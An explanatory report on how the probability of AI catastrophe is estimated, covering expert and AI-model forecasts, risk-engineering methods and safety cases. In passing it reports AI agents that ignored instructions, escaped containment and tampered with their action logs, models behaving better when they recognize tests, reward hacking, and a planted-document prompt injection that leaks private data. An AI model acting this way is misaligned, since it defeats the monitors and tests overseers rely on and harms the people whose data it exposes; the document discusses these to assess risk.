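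Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports criticism that the 2023 survey was biased towards alarm. Grace and colleagues had checked for this by comparing response rates across groups, and found that most were similar. This check would not detect a bias if the more worried people within each group were more likely to reply. There may also be a bias in the other direction, since people who are hopeful about AI are more likely to make a career of it. A median of 5% among thousands of researchers shows that concern about extinction is common in the field, but it is much weaker evidence that the risk is about 5%, since one change of wording moved the median to 10%.

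### The expert panel of May and June 2026

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP, 2025) describes a more careful attempt, which uses monthly surveys of 339 experts, including computer scientists, economists and people who work in the industry.

In the survey of May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for an overall probability of an AI-related catastrophe that kills over a tenth of humanity, and for separate probabilities for slow and rapid progress. The median expert's overall answers were 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100.

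For 2050, the median expert gave 1% in the slow scenario, in which AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant, and 5% in the rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical work. Suppose for simplicity that these are the only two possibilities and that q is the chance of rapid progress. The overall probability should then be

P = q × 5% + (1 − q) × 1%

An overall answer of 2% fits q = 25%. The 2030 answers give almost the same q and the 2100 answers give 38%, so the three sets are reasonably consistent. This consistency wasn't guaranteed, because each median can come from a different expert, and AI could also progress at a pace in between.

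Splitting the question this way helps readers who disagree with the panel about the speed of AI progress. A reader who is sure that progress will be rapid can use the 5% instead of the 2%. If they still think 5% is far too low, they must disagree with the panel about what happens once such systems exist.

In their written explanations, optimists and pessimists agreed that fast progress is more dangerous because it leaves governments and companies less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a catastrophe would grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to force governments to act first. Carlsmith and the superforecasters had the same disagreement over his step about disempowerment.

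### Asking AI models

In September 2026 the institute also began to publish forecasts by AI models. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces a public dashboard called the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO). The dashboard uses the four highest-scoring models on a general index of AI capabilities, with at most one from each model family. At launch these were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic.

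Every week, each model chooses its own web searches, reads the results, and submits its probabilities with a short explanation and its main sources, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026). The dashboard then shows the median of the four models' probabilities.

On September 10, the models estimated the chance that AI will be the proximate cause of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity. Their estimates were 0.01% within 12 months, 0.47% by the end of 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The 2030 estimate is close to the human experts' 0.3%, but the 2050 estimate is three times the experts'.

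The two groups' answers also distribute the risk differently over time. The experts' answers imply a risk of somewhat under 0.1% a year throughout the century. The models' answers imply about 0.1% a year until 2030, almost 0.3% a year from then until 2050, and about 0.14% a year after that.

For 2050, the median of the four models' forecasts was 6%. Opus 5 gave the lowest, 1.5%, and GPT-6 Astra gave the highest, 7.5%. The other two must average 6%, so neither can be below 4.5%, and Opus 5's forecast was at least 3 percentage points below each of the others. This fivefold range is small compared with the range among people. But two companies built all four models from much the same kind of text, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between four people who had worked separately.

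The models can also look up what experts have said, including those on the institute's own panel. A model that has read "0.3% by 2030" and answers 0.47% adds little new evidence. And developers train their models in how to talk about AI risk, which could push these forecasts up or down without anybody intending it.

AIRO's main advantage is that the institute can ask a model hundreds of related questions and repeat them every week. For example, it asks how the risk would change if AI advanced faster than expected over the next six months. Each model assumed a capability score that, by its own forecast, AI had only a 25% chance of exceeding. The forecast probability of catastrophe by 2030 then rose by a factor of 1.42, which would take 0.47% to about 0.67%.

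AIRO has separate questions about disempowerment, in which people lose control but may survive, and about smaller incidents that misaligned systems cause. These questions matter for misspecified objectives because the main forecast counts only deaths and includes those caused by any kind of AI.

### Why 10% and 0.3% can both be right

MIT's Delphi study gives much higher estimates than LEAP or AIRO. Its experts put the chance of catastrophe by 2030 above 10% for 18 risks. The table compares the surveys. In it, "Delphi catastrophe" means more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on a similar scale.

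| Who answered | Event | Cause | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 (median) | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | AI advances of any kind | None | 5% |
| AI researchers, 2023 (median) | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | Inability to control AI | None | 10% |
| Delphi experts, late 2025 (mean) | Delphi catastrophe | Dangerous capabilities | 2030 | 21.5%, or 12% with mitigations |
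| Delphi experts, late 2025 (mean) | Delphi catastrophe | Misalignment | 2030 | About 17%, or 9% with mitigations |
| LEAP experts, mid-2026 (median) | 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | AI of any kind | 2050 | 62% |
| LEAP experts, mid-2026 (median) | Over a tenth of humanity dies | AI of any kind | 2030 | 0.3% |
| LEAP experts, mid-2026 (median) | Over a tenth of humanity dies | AI of any kind | 2050 | 2% |
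| AIRO's four models, September 2026 (median) | Over a tenth of humanity dies | AI of any kind | 2030 | 0.47% |
| AIRO's four models, September 2026 (median) | Over a tenth of humanity dies | AI of any kind | 2050 | 6% |

The Delphi experts put the chance of a million deaths at 10%, while the LEAP experts put the chance that a tenth of humanity dies at 0.3%. The estimates differ mostly because a tenth of humanity is 800 times as many people as a million. In Steinhardt's data on past disasters, events with ten times as many deaths were about a tenth as frequent. If AI disasters followed the same curve, the Delphi estimate would imply only about a 0.01% chance that a tenth of humanity dies. LEAP's 0.3% is well above that, so on this comparison the LEAP experts are more pessimistic than the Delphi experts, though nobody knows whether AI disasters follow the curve.

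The Delphi experts could count an outcome as catastrophic if it caused a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or "authoritarian lock-in," so most of the outcomes they had in mind may not have involved a million deaths. Noetel acknowledges that these thresholds may not be equally bad, and that a permanent authoritarian regime might be comparable to 100 million deaths rather than one million.

LEAP's answers about the smaller event are easier to compare with the Delphi figures because they use the same financial threshold. The experts gave the event a 62% chance of happening by 2050 and, if it does, a 25% chance of happening by 2031. Multiplying the two gives about a 15% chance by 2031, which is in the same range as the Delphi figures for single risks.

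Some disagreement remains. The Delphi figures imply at least a 21.5% chance that one or more of the 24 risks becomes a catastrophe, because that is the figure for the most likely one. LEAP's figure is 15%, even though its event requires far fewer deaths. Part of the reason may be that the Delphi figures are means and LEAP's are medians. In the example of five experts above, the mean was 9.1% and the median was 0.3%. The difference may also be partly because each Delphi participant rated only the risks in their own field, and people who specialize in a risk may take it more seriously than others do.

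The Delphi study is the only one of the three recent surveys in the table with a separate figure for misalignment. Adding what the study calls pragmatic mitigations lowers the figure from about 17% to 9%. The researchers deliberately kept the description of these mitigations short, so one expert may have imagined a few voluntary tests and another a strict licensing system. The misalignment category also overlaps with the dangerous capabilities category, which covers harm from misuse, misalignment and accidents. Misalignment also includes systems that learned a bad goal from a good reward, so neither figure is an estimate for misspecified objectives alone.

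The experts' average estimate for dangerous capabilities has a 95% interval from 16.9% to 26.4%. This interval describes how much the average might have changed with a different sample of similar experts. It doesn't mean that the true probability is likely to be in that range, because the interval would have been just as narrow if all 272 experts had shared the same mistake.

### What people at the laboratories say

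Many of the highest estimates come from individuals, including people who build AI systems or recently did. Some of these estimates are much harder to compare than they look.

| Person | Date | Probability | Outcome | Deadline or condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | September 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None stated |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | September 2026 | Above 10% | Extinction | Within a decade |
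| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | September 2026 | 70% | Extinction | Within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown |
| Alex Turner, formerly Google DeepMind | October 2026 | One in three | AI kills humanity | Within ten years |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly Google DeepMind and OpenAI | By October 2026 | About 50% | Extinction | None stated |
| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | 2026 | At least 10% | Extinction | None stated |

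People who repeat an estimate can easily leave out or change what it measures. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute describes Amodei's figure as a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades. His wording could also cover a lasting dictatorship or a terrible war that most people survive, so his own estimate for extinction could be well below 25%.

Klainerman (2026) includes Williams's 70% and Irving's estimate in a note in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* Williams's figure applies only if governments do not regulate AI and companies do not agree to slow down. If he thought there was an even chance of that, this scenario would contribute 35 percentage points to his overall risk. Readers can't work out his P(doom) without knowing how likely he thinks the scenario is.

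Turner led the work on the power-seeking theorems discussed earlier. EconoTimes' *Alex Turner Puts AI’s 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity* (2026) reports that he gave the one-in-three estimate at a summit on October 23 and said that an AI system could cause such an outcome without being told to, so his figure is mainly about misalignment. He added that the risk "depends on what we do next," and he asked companies to slow their largest training runs. Nanda called his own figure of at least 10% "ridiculously high," according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. He meant that the risk itself is far too high to accept.

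Older lists of P(doom) figures vary even more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* gives 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy and less than 0.01% for Yann LeCun. It gives 10–20% for Geoffrey Hinton and 20% for Yoshua Bengio, who both helped to invent modern AI and shared the Turing Award with LeCun. It also gives 46% for Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, but this was one of several estimates he published together in 2023. The 46% was his probability that humanity would irreversibly spoil its future in any way within ten years of building powerful AI. He put the probability of an AI takeover at 22% and of most people dying within those ten years at 20%. The 22% is the closest of the three to the risk from misaligned systems, and lists that give only the 46% show a figure more than twice as high.

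In September 2026, Christiano said he saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). His statement is clear about the outcome and fairly clear about the timing, but "meaningful risk" could mean 2% or 30%.

People at AI laboratories know things that outside forecasters don't, because they use models before release and see failures that companies fix without publicizing them. But the estimates they give in public are a poor sample of what people at the laboratories believe. Researchers who expect extinction have a strong reason to say so publicly, and newspapers have a reason to report it, while colleagues who think the risk is 0.1% may never mention it because nobody asks them.

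A survey can reach some of those quieter colleagues. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports on a survey from autumn 2026 in which more than half of the participating AI researchers favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. Worry about the pace therefore extends beyond the few people who give interviews. But the question was about policy, so we can't infer from the answers how likely the researchers think a catastrophe is. Someone could want to slow down because of a 1% risk of extinction, or because they worry about jobs. Someone who puts the risk at 20% could still oppose slowing down because they expect a less careful country to take the lead.

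### How good forecasters have been at predicting AI

Nobody can check these probabilities against catastrophes, but many of the people who gave them have also predicted how fast AI would improve. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of such predictions with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and Todd thinks a reader would have predicted well by expecting whatever they promised in six months to arrive in six to 18 months.

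Todd, a member of LEAP, included his own mistakes. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 94% by September. He also predicted a score of 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026, but AI had reached 53% by the end of 2025. Both predictions were higher than most people's.

The largest forecasting errors were about mathematics. More than 1,000 researchers answered AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, and their median date for AI solving a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad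 in 2035 and the median expert expected it in 2030, but it happened in 2025.

Forecasters did better on AI's effects outside the laboratory. Most expected no large change in employment or economic growth by now, and there hasn't been one. But they underestimated revenue. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annual revenue to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, and it passed that by July.

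Forecasts of catastrophe are probably also too low to some extent, since everybody on the panel gave higher risks for faster progress. Using the panel's forecast for rapid progress instead of its overall forecast would raise the estimated risk from 0.3% to 1% by 2030, and from 2% to 5% by 2050. Even these higher figures are far below Turner's estimate of one in three within ten years. The panel and Turner disagree mostly about whether people could keep control of very capable AI, and a score on a mathematics test gives little information about that.

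A forecaster could be wrong about both. People who were surprised by AI in the same direction for several years may have a poor understanding of what these systems can do, which could also distort their answers about control. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* shows how the two kinds of error can combine. In the study, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity estimated the yearly risk that people would cause an epidemic with 100,000 deaths. Their median estimate was 0.3%, but it rose to 1.5% if language models gained several abilities, including the ability to match a leading team of virologists on a test of laboratory problems. Most of the experts thought that models would not match the virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 did so in 2025. Their overall forecast was therefore out of date almost as soon as they had made it, even if they had reasoned soundly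 about what such a model would do.

In July 2026, an AI model matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, the institute's test, which uses ordinary questions whose answers are known fairly soon. Search tools contribute a lot to the models' performance. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that in a fall 2025 tournament, good supporting software improved forecasts about as much as nine months of progress in the models.

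This is a good reason to take AIRO seriously on next year's cybercrime losses. It is a much weaker reason to trust its 6% for 2050, because the usual scoring hardly notices errors about rare events. If an event has a true probability p and a forecaster always says q, the forecaster's Brier score is on average worse than a perfect forecaster's by

(q − p)²

Suppose the true probability p is 0.3% and the forecaster says 3%, which is ten times too high. The penalty is about 0.0007, the same as for saying 47.3% for a coin toss, which is a minor error. Two forecasters can therefore have the same score on ForecastBench even if one of them overstates every small risk tenfold.

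Forecasters who predict next month's events can learn from their mistakes every month, but no person or AI model has had that kind of practice with forecasts for 2050. The habits that make superforecasters accurate over a few months, such as expecting things to stay roughly as they are, may also have led them to underestimate the speed of AI progress.

People will be able to check some of the panel's forecasts soon. LEAP's experts estimate about a 15% chance that AI will have caused an event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2031. An event like that next year would suggest that the panel had underestimated the risk of ordinary accidents and attacks. It would be much weaker evidence about the 0.3% estimate, unless the cause was a system that people had tried and failed to stop.

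## Estimating the risk as engineers do for power plants and aircraft

Engineers also have to estimate the probability of disasters that have hardly ever happened. The US Federal Aviation Administration requires that failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely occur less than once in a billion flight hours. That is one failure in 114,155 years of continuous flight, according to Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. By the rule of three, proving this by counting would take three billion hours without a failure, so nobody can do it before an aircraft enters service. Engineers instead find out how often the parts fail and calculate how often enough of them would fail together to cause such a failure.

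Engineers estimate the risk of failure in power plants and aircraft using probabilistic risk assessment. This method multiplies probabilities, as Carlsmith's six steps do, but many of its inputs are measured frequencies. Jackson and colleagues trace the modern version to the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. That study was the first large one to combine event trees and fault trees to estimate the chance of a catastrophic failure.

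### A tree with three safeguards

An event tree starts with something going wrong and branches at each safeguard, which either holds or fails. Suppose a power plant loses its outside electricity once every ten years and then needs a backup generator to run its cooling pumps. It has three generators, which the operators try in turn, and each fails 1 time in 10.

| What happens after the outage | Chance |
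|---|---|
| The first generator works | 90% |
| The first fails and the second works | 9% |
| The first two fail and the third works | 0.9% |
| All three fail | 0.1% |

If the failures are independent, the pumps lose all power in 1 outage out of 1,000, or once in 10,000 years.

A fault tree works backward from the disaster to its causes. The pumps have no power if the outside supply *and* all three generators fail. A generator fails if its battery is flat *or* it has no fuel *or* somebody has left a valve closed. Engineers multiply the probabilities of independent causes that must all occur. When any one cause is enough, they add the probabilities, which is approximately correct if they are small. If the three causes of generator failure have probabilities of 5%, 4% and 1%, the generator fails about 10% of the time.

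Drawing the fault tree can also reveal that the same cause appears in several places. Suppose all three generators are in the basement, and in 1 outage out of 50 a flood disables all of them. Each generator still fails 1 time in 10 overall, so its chance of failing without a flood is a little lower, about 8.2%. The chance that all three fail is now

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.082³ ≈ 0.0205

This is about twenty times higher than before, and the pumps lose power about once every 490 years. Almost all of the risk comes from the flood. A fourth generator in the basement would lower the 2.05% only to 2.00%, but moving one of the existing three from the basement to an upper floor would lower it to about 0.27%. At Fukushima in 2011, an earthquake cut off the outside power, the tsunami then flooded most of the emergency generators, and three reactors melted down.

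Engineers rarely know a failure rate exactly. If each generator's rate could be anywhere from 5% to 20%, the chance that all three fail independently is between 1 in 8,000 and 1 in 125. With more inputs, analysts have a computer draw each one at random from its range, thousands of times, and report how widely the total risk varies. But this covers only the uncertainty about causes in the tree. An analyst who forgot about the flood would give 1 in 125 as the worst case, and the true risk would be more than twice that.

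### SaferAI's models of cyberattacks

Murray and colleagues work at SaferAI, an organization that studies how to manage AI risks. Their method measures how much AI adds to a danger that already exists. Analysts choose a set of attack scenarios and divide each into factors they can estimate. They estimate the damage without AI, then choose indicators of what AI can do, such as benchmark scores. Experts judge how a given score would change each factor, and a simulation combines their answers. For a cyberattack, the calculation is

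yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose 100 criminal groups each make 10 attempts a year. Each attempt has three steps, with success rates of 50%, 40% and 10%, so 2% of attempts succeed. If each success does $1 million of damage, the total is $20 million a year. Now suppose AI raises the success rates to 60%, 50% and 20% and doubles the number of attempts. The damage rises to $120 million a year, six times as much, even though no single factor has more than doubled.

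The output is a checkable prediction, such as "there is an X% chance that these attacks will do more than $Y of damage this year." If a model predicted ten times the usual damage and the next year's losses looked normal, Murray and colleagues would know that it needed correcting.

So far SaferAI has mainly applied the method to cyberattacks. In a companion study, its researchers used two cybersecurity benchmarks as indicators and found that AI increased the risk across the types of attack they modeled. In some scenarios AI made each attack more likely to work, while in others it allowed more attempts or made attacks possible for less skilled people. Murray and colleagues also intend the method for biological weapons, manipulation and loss of control, but have tested it much less in those areas.

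The experts' estimates have the same weaknesses as any expert survey. Few people know both AI and the relevant field well, so SaferAI also asks language models to imitate experts. Jackson and colleagues worry that this is circular, because the models are estimating the risk of systems like themselves. Some participants in their workshop were concerned that the approach is new and has little evidence to support it.

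### Ranges instead of failure rates

An engineer can draw a power grid as generators, transformers and circuit breakers, look up how often each fails, and combine the rates. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) points out that nobody can divide a neural network into parts like these. An AI system may also discover ways to fail its designers never considered. The paper says that for a traditional risk assessor, this is like modeling "a control system whose logic could spontaneously rewrite itself during operation."

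Their framework therefore doesn't require failure rates. Assessors start with a long list of the things an AI system can do, the dangerous subjects it knows about, the tools and access it has, and the parts of society it could affect. For each item, they ask what harm would become possible if that item alone reached its highest plausible level. They also look for dangerous pairs, such as detailed knowledge of hacking and privileged access to a company's computers.

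The assessors then trace each danger to its effects. In one example, a company's assistant reads documents from outside, and an attacker plants a document with hidden instructions. The assistant stores it, retrieves it weeks later while answering an ordinary question, and sends private data to the attacker.

For each scenario, the assessors choose a likelihood range and a severity range, each spanning roughly a factor of ten or more. A spreadsheet combines these into a report card, and the assessors include their evidence and assumptions with it. A range such as "between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000" avoids the false precision of a figure like 0.04%, but it still depends on the assessors' judgment.

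Wisakanto and colleagues divide harms into those caused by incompetence, when a system fails at something people want, and those caused by competence, when it succeeds at something they don't want. A misspecified objective mainly causes the second kind. They consider these harms harder to assess, because testing whether the system does its job will not reveal them, and expect them to be larger.

Murray and colleagues report that the framework suggests estimating a scenario's likelihood from three probabilities: that the dangerous capability exists, that somebody misuses it, and that the misuse leads to harm. The second doesn't fit a misspecified objective, because harm can occur without anyone misusing the capability. An assessor would have to replace it with the probability that the system itself uses the capability harmfully, the probability people disagree about most.

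### Writing scenarios for insurers

A tree can include only causes that somebody has thought of. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) try to miss fewer of them by borrowing a method from insurance. The US government's terrorism insurance program has asked insurers to estimate their losses from a hypothetical attack in which a car bomb spreads radioactive material over part of Atlanta. The scenario specifies the street corner, the time of day and the wind, so that insurers can work out which customers would be affected.

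The proposal is to do this regularly for AI. One team writes a detailed scenario, and a separate group of underwriters, the people who price insurance, estimates how often it would happen and how much it would cost. Multiplying the two gives its expected yearly loss, which the organizers add to a running total before starting on the next scenario. An analyst who considers only past events will underestimate this total. For each imagined scenario, the average shortfall is

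(1 − π) × frequency × loss

where π is the chance that the analyst would have thought of the scenario anyway. For example, a disaster that happens once in 500 years and costs $50 billion has an expected loss of $100 million a year. If π is 30%, the analyst's estimate is on average $70 million too low.

Carpenter and colleagues want the writers and underwriters to work separately because a vivid story can make a disaster seem more likely than it is. Underwriters who didn't write the story find it easier to be skeptical. The process can still exaggerate the risk if the underwriters are as frightened as the writers.

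In the paper's detailed AI scenario, a terrorist uses AI to make a nerve agent and releases it on the New York subway. This is misuse, and the paper doesn't estimate its probability or the risk from AI in general. The method would also be harder to use for a system with a wrong objective, because such a system might learn which scenarios people had prepared for and do something else. Carpenter and colleagues raise this problem and suggest keeping some scenarios secret from AI systems.

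### Why a wrong objective is harder to model than a cyberattack

People who model cyberattacks can start from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of attackers' techniques. Jackson and colleagues note that there is no similar catalog for loss of control, and no history of such events from which to compile one.

An event tree for a wrong objective might begin with an AI agent that could score well on its task by attacking another company. One safeguard is the agent's training, which should make it refuse. Another is a monitor that watches its actions, and a third is a sandbox, a closed environment it shouldn't be able to leave. The tree has the same structure as the one for the generators, but nobody knows the probabilities of its branches.

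A failure rate for training is hard to estimate because it depends so much on the task, as METR found when it tested o3 for reward hacking. A generator also fails more often in the cold, but engineers know roughly which conditions it will face. A general-purpose AI agent can be given almost any task, and its developer may replace it with a new model a few months later.

The safeguards also share causes of failure. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model good at writing malicious software is probably also good at avoiding detection, yet most current risk models treat such factors as independent. Accounting for these dependencies quickly becomes difficult, because n factors form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 45 pairs for ten factors. Analysts usually have no data on any of the pairs, so a more detailed model can easily be less reliable.

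A capable system with a wrong objective is a shared cause of failure, because the same system may try to defeat every safeguard. Some agents in the Hugging Face attack ignored their instructions, escaped the environment meant to contain them, and tampered with the records of their actions. If the monitor is another copy of the agent's model, a flaw from training could affect both. For such a system, the chance that all three safeguards fail may be much closer to 1 in 50 than to 1 in 1,000, even if each works 90% of the time in separate tests.

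Those separate tests may be misleading, since a model may recognize a test and behave better than it would in ordinary use. Suppose a developer runs 3,000 tests and sees no harmful behavior. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1 in 1,000 on the rate of harmful behavior, but only if the model behaves the same way in tests as it does elsewhere. If it recognizes 90% of the tests and always behaves well in those, only the other 300 provide any evidence, and the limit rises to 1 in 100. If it recognizes all of them, they provide no upper limit. Engineers at power plants don't have this problem, because generators don't work better when they are being inspected.

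The biggest difference may be that cyberattacks happen all the time, so analysts can compare a model with last year's losses, though estimates of those losses vary a lot between sources. They can also test parts of the model, for example by giving some novice hackers access to an AI system and measuring how much better they do than novices without it. Analysts can't wait for an AI catastrophe to test a model of one, because the model is meant to help prevent it.

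The workshop's participants favored building several models with different assumptions over relying on one. Two models might give estimates of the total risk that differ by a factor of 100 and still both show that better monitoring reduces it more than better training does. A company could act on that result without knowing the total. The participants also thought that many current models give a lower limit on the risk, because they cover only a few of the ways things could go wrong. A low total from such a model is therefore poor evidence that a system is safe.

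### Safety cases

The main alternative to a numerical risk estimate is a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A company might argue that an AI agent can't do serious damage in its offices because the agent has no access to customer data, can't reach the internet, and works under a monitor that has caught nearly every attack in tests. Critics can examine each claim separately.

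The argument fails if an essential claim is false. OpenAI intended the agents in its hacking test to work without internet access, but a safety case that relied on this would have been wrong. Wisakanto and colleagues also worry that a company will describe the system's use too narrowly, because a narrow claim is easier to defend. The agent may be safe in the office that the safety case describes but dangerous in another.

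Some researchers have tried to assign probabilities to the claims in an argument. If the argument needs ten independent claims and a company is 99% sure of each, the company can be only about 90% sure of the conclusion. To be 99.9% sure of the conclusion, it would have to be 99.99% sure of every claim. Few claims about an AI system's behavior have that much support, and the claims are rarely independent.

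In September 2026, two months after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI wrote that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any of their most advanced reinforcement learning runs. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

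OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes several layers of protection. Researchers keep new models in sandboxes and train the most advanced ones without live internet access. OpenAI tests a model's alignment before staff use it, then monitors the model closely. Released models have further protections against misuse and misalignment. A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

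An event tree could include all these layers, but calculating a probability would require knowing how often each one fails and which causes of failure they share. The 35-second delay, for instance, starts when somebody gives the order, and OpenAI took weeks to understand what the agents on the message board were doing.

Companies mostly state their own standards in words rather than numbers. OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* commits the company not to release a model with highly dangerous capabilities until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Anthropic concluded in 2025 that there was a very low but not completely negligible risk of misaligned actions by its model Claude Opus 4 contributing significantly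 to a later catastrophe.

Laws are not much more exact about probability. As Jackson and colleagues describe it, California's law on advanced AI applies to risks that could plausibly contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The law gives figures for the harm but no probability for "plausibly," whereas the aviation rule specifies one in a billion. The European Union's code of practice calls for developers to use "state of the art" methods to model risk but doesn't define them.

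The lack of a number matters most when a company has paused work on a dangerous model and has to decide whether to resume. *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, describes a literature search, done with Claude, for standards that a company should meet before resuming. The search found no numerical standard for the risk itself, and the usual requirement was to reduce it "to an acceptable level." One proposal would require stronger evidence to resume work than to stop it. This would at least prevent a company from restarting as soon as the immediate alarm had passed, but the proposal doesn't specify how much evidence is enough either.

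## Objections to ranking misspecified AI among the leading catastrophic risks

Nobody can measure the risk from AI, but some people have still ranked it against other dangers. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated how likely each of several dangers is to cause an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. These are some of his estimates:

| Danger | Chance of existential catastrophe |
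|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Supervolcanoes | 1 in 10,000 |
| Asteroids and comets | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| All dangers, including others he considered | 1 in 6 |

Ord's 1 in 10 estimate for "unaligned AI" covers every kind of misalignment, not only misspecified objectives. Shulman and Thornley explain in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that he reached it by multiplying two probabilities: a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2120 and a 20% chance that it would then lead to existential catastrophe.

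By Ord's estimates, AI would be only as risky as engineered pandemics if his figure for AI is three times too high, and only as risky as nuclear war if it is a hundred times too high. Well-informed people's credences about AI differ by more than a factor of a hundred, so AI's first place in his ranking is far from secure. David Thorstad, for example, thinks Ord's figures are exaggerated. Other critics focus on the estimate for pandemics. If 7,000 survivors could rebuild the population, a pathogen would have to kill more than 99.9999% of people to cause extinction. This criticism may be right, but lowering the estimate for pandemics would widen the gap between them and AI.

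In 2023 hundreds of AI researchers signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal ..." The statement does not rank these three risks.

The US government asked for a more thorough comparison after Congress passed a law on catastrophic risks in 2022, and the research organization RAND carried it out. In RAND's report, *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, Henry Willis, Anu Narayanan and colleagues (2024) examined AI, asteroids and comets, nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and supervolcanoes. They did not rank the six by probability, and they called the likelihood of a catastrophe involving AI "deeply uncertain."

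The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 expert panel did compare AI with other causes of catastrophe. The institute asked for the probability that a catastrophe from any cause would kill over a tenth of humanity within five years, and calculated what share of it each expert attributed to AI. The median share was 67% if AI progresses rapidly and about 30% if it progresses slowly. With rapid progress, the median estimates by 2100 were 10% for AI and 15% for all causes, which leaves about 5% for everything else. The answers for slow progress also leave about 5%, so AI's share differs between the two scenarios mainly because the experts' estimate for AI differs.

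These shares include misuse. Even if only a third of the 10% came from misspecified objectives, they would account for about 3%, compared with 5% for all non-AI dangers combined, and would still be one of the leading risks.

### Comparing a credence with a frequency

Geologists have identified 47 supereruptions, the largest kind of volcanic eruption, and Willis and colleagues put their frequency at about one every 15,000 years. Ord's estimate of 1 in 10 for AI is not based on any such record. Someone could reasonably object that putting both numbers in one ranking treats a belief as if it were a measurement. Willis and colleagues similarly worried that comparing such different risks mainly by probability "would submerge more information than it would reveal."

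The estimate for supervolcanoes, like the one for AI, depends on a credence. One eruption every 15,000 years is a chance of about 0.67% per century, and Ord's estimate of existential catastrophe from supervolcanoes is 0.01%. These figures imply that about one supereruption in 67 would be an existential catastrophe, but nobody has measured that fraction. Willis and colleagues report low confidence in the current understanding of when a catastrophe would cause extinction or the collapse of civilization. For nuclear war, even the chance of the event is a credence, and the published estimates that Willis and colleagues found for this century range from negligible to over 80%. A ranking that excluded credences would have to leave out nuclear war and engineered pandemics as well as AI.

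A better version of the objection is that dangers often rank at the top of a list because somebody overestimated them. Suppose people study 90 dangers, each with a true risk of 0.1%. A third of the estimates are ten times too low, a third are correct, and a third are ten times too high. Thirty of the dangers will then appear to have a risk of 1% and will rank above a danger with a correctly estimated risk of 0.5%.

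This is a good reason to lower an uncertain estimate before comparing it with a measured one, and the less reliable the estimate is, the more it should be lowered. The estimate of AI risk should probably come down a lot. How far is a matter of judgment, but the argument gives no reason to lower it to zero.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that forecasts of AI catastrophe are reliable enough for policy. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will change the world over decades, as electricity did. Factories took about 40 years to get the full benefit of electric motors because their owners had to redesign the buildings and reorganize the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread especially slowly where mistakes are dangerous, such as in hospitals and power plants, which would give people time to add audits, monitoring and limits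 on what AI systems can access. They also expect controlling AI to become a large part of many jobs.

Critics also argue that a system that took its instructions as literally as the one in the paperclip story would fail at much simpler tasks first. A company that had seen those failures, they say, would not let it run a factory or anything larger.

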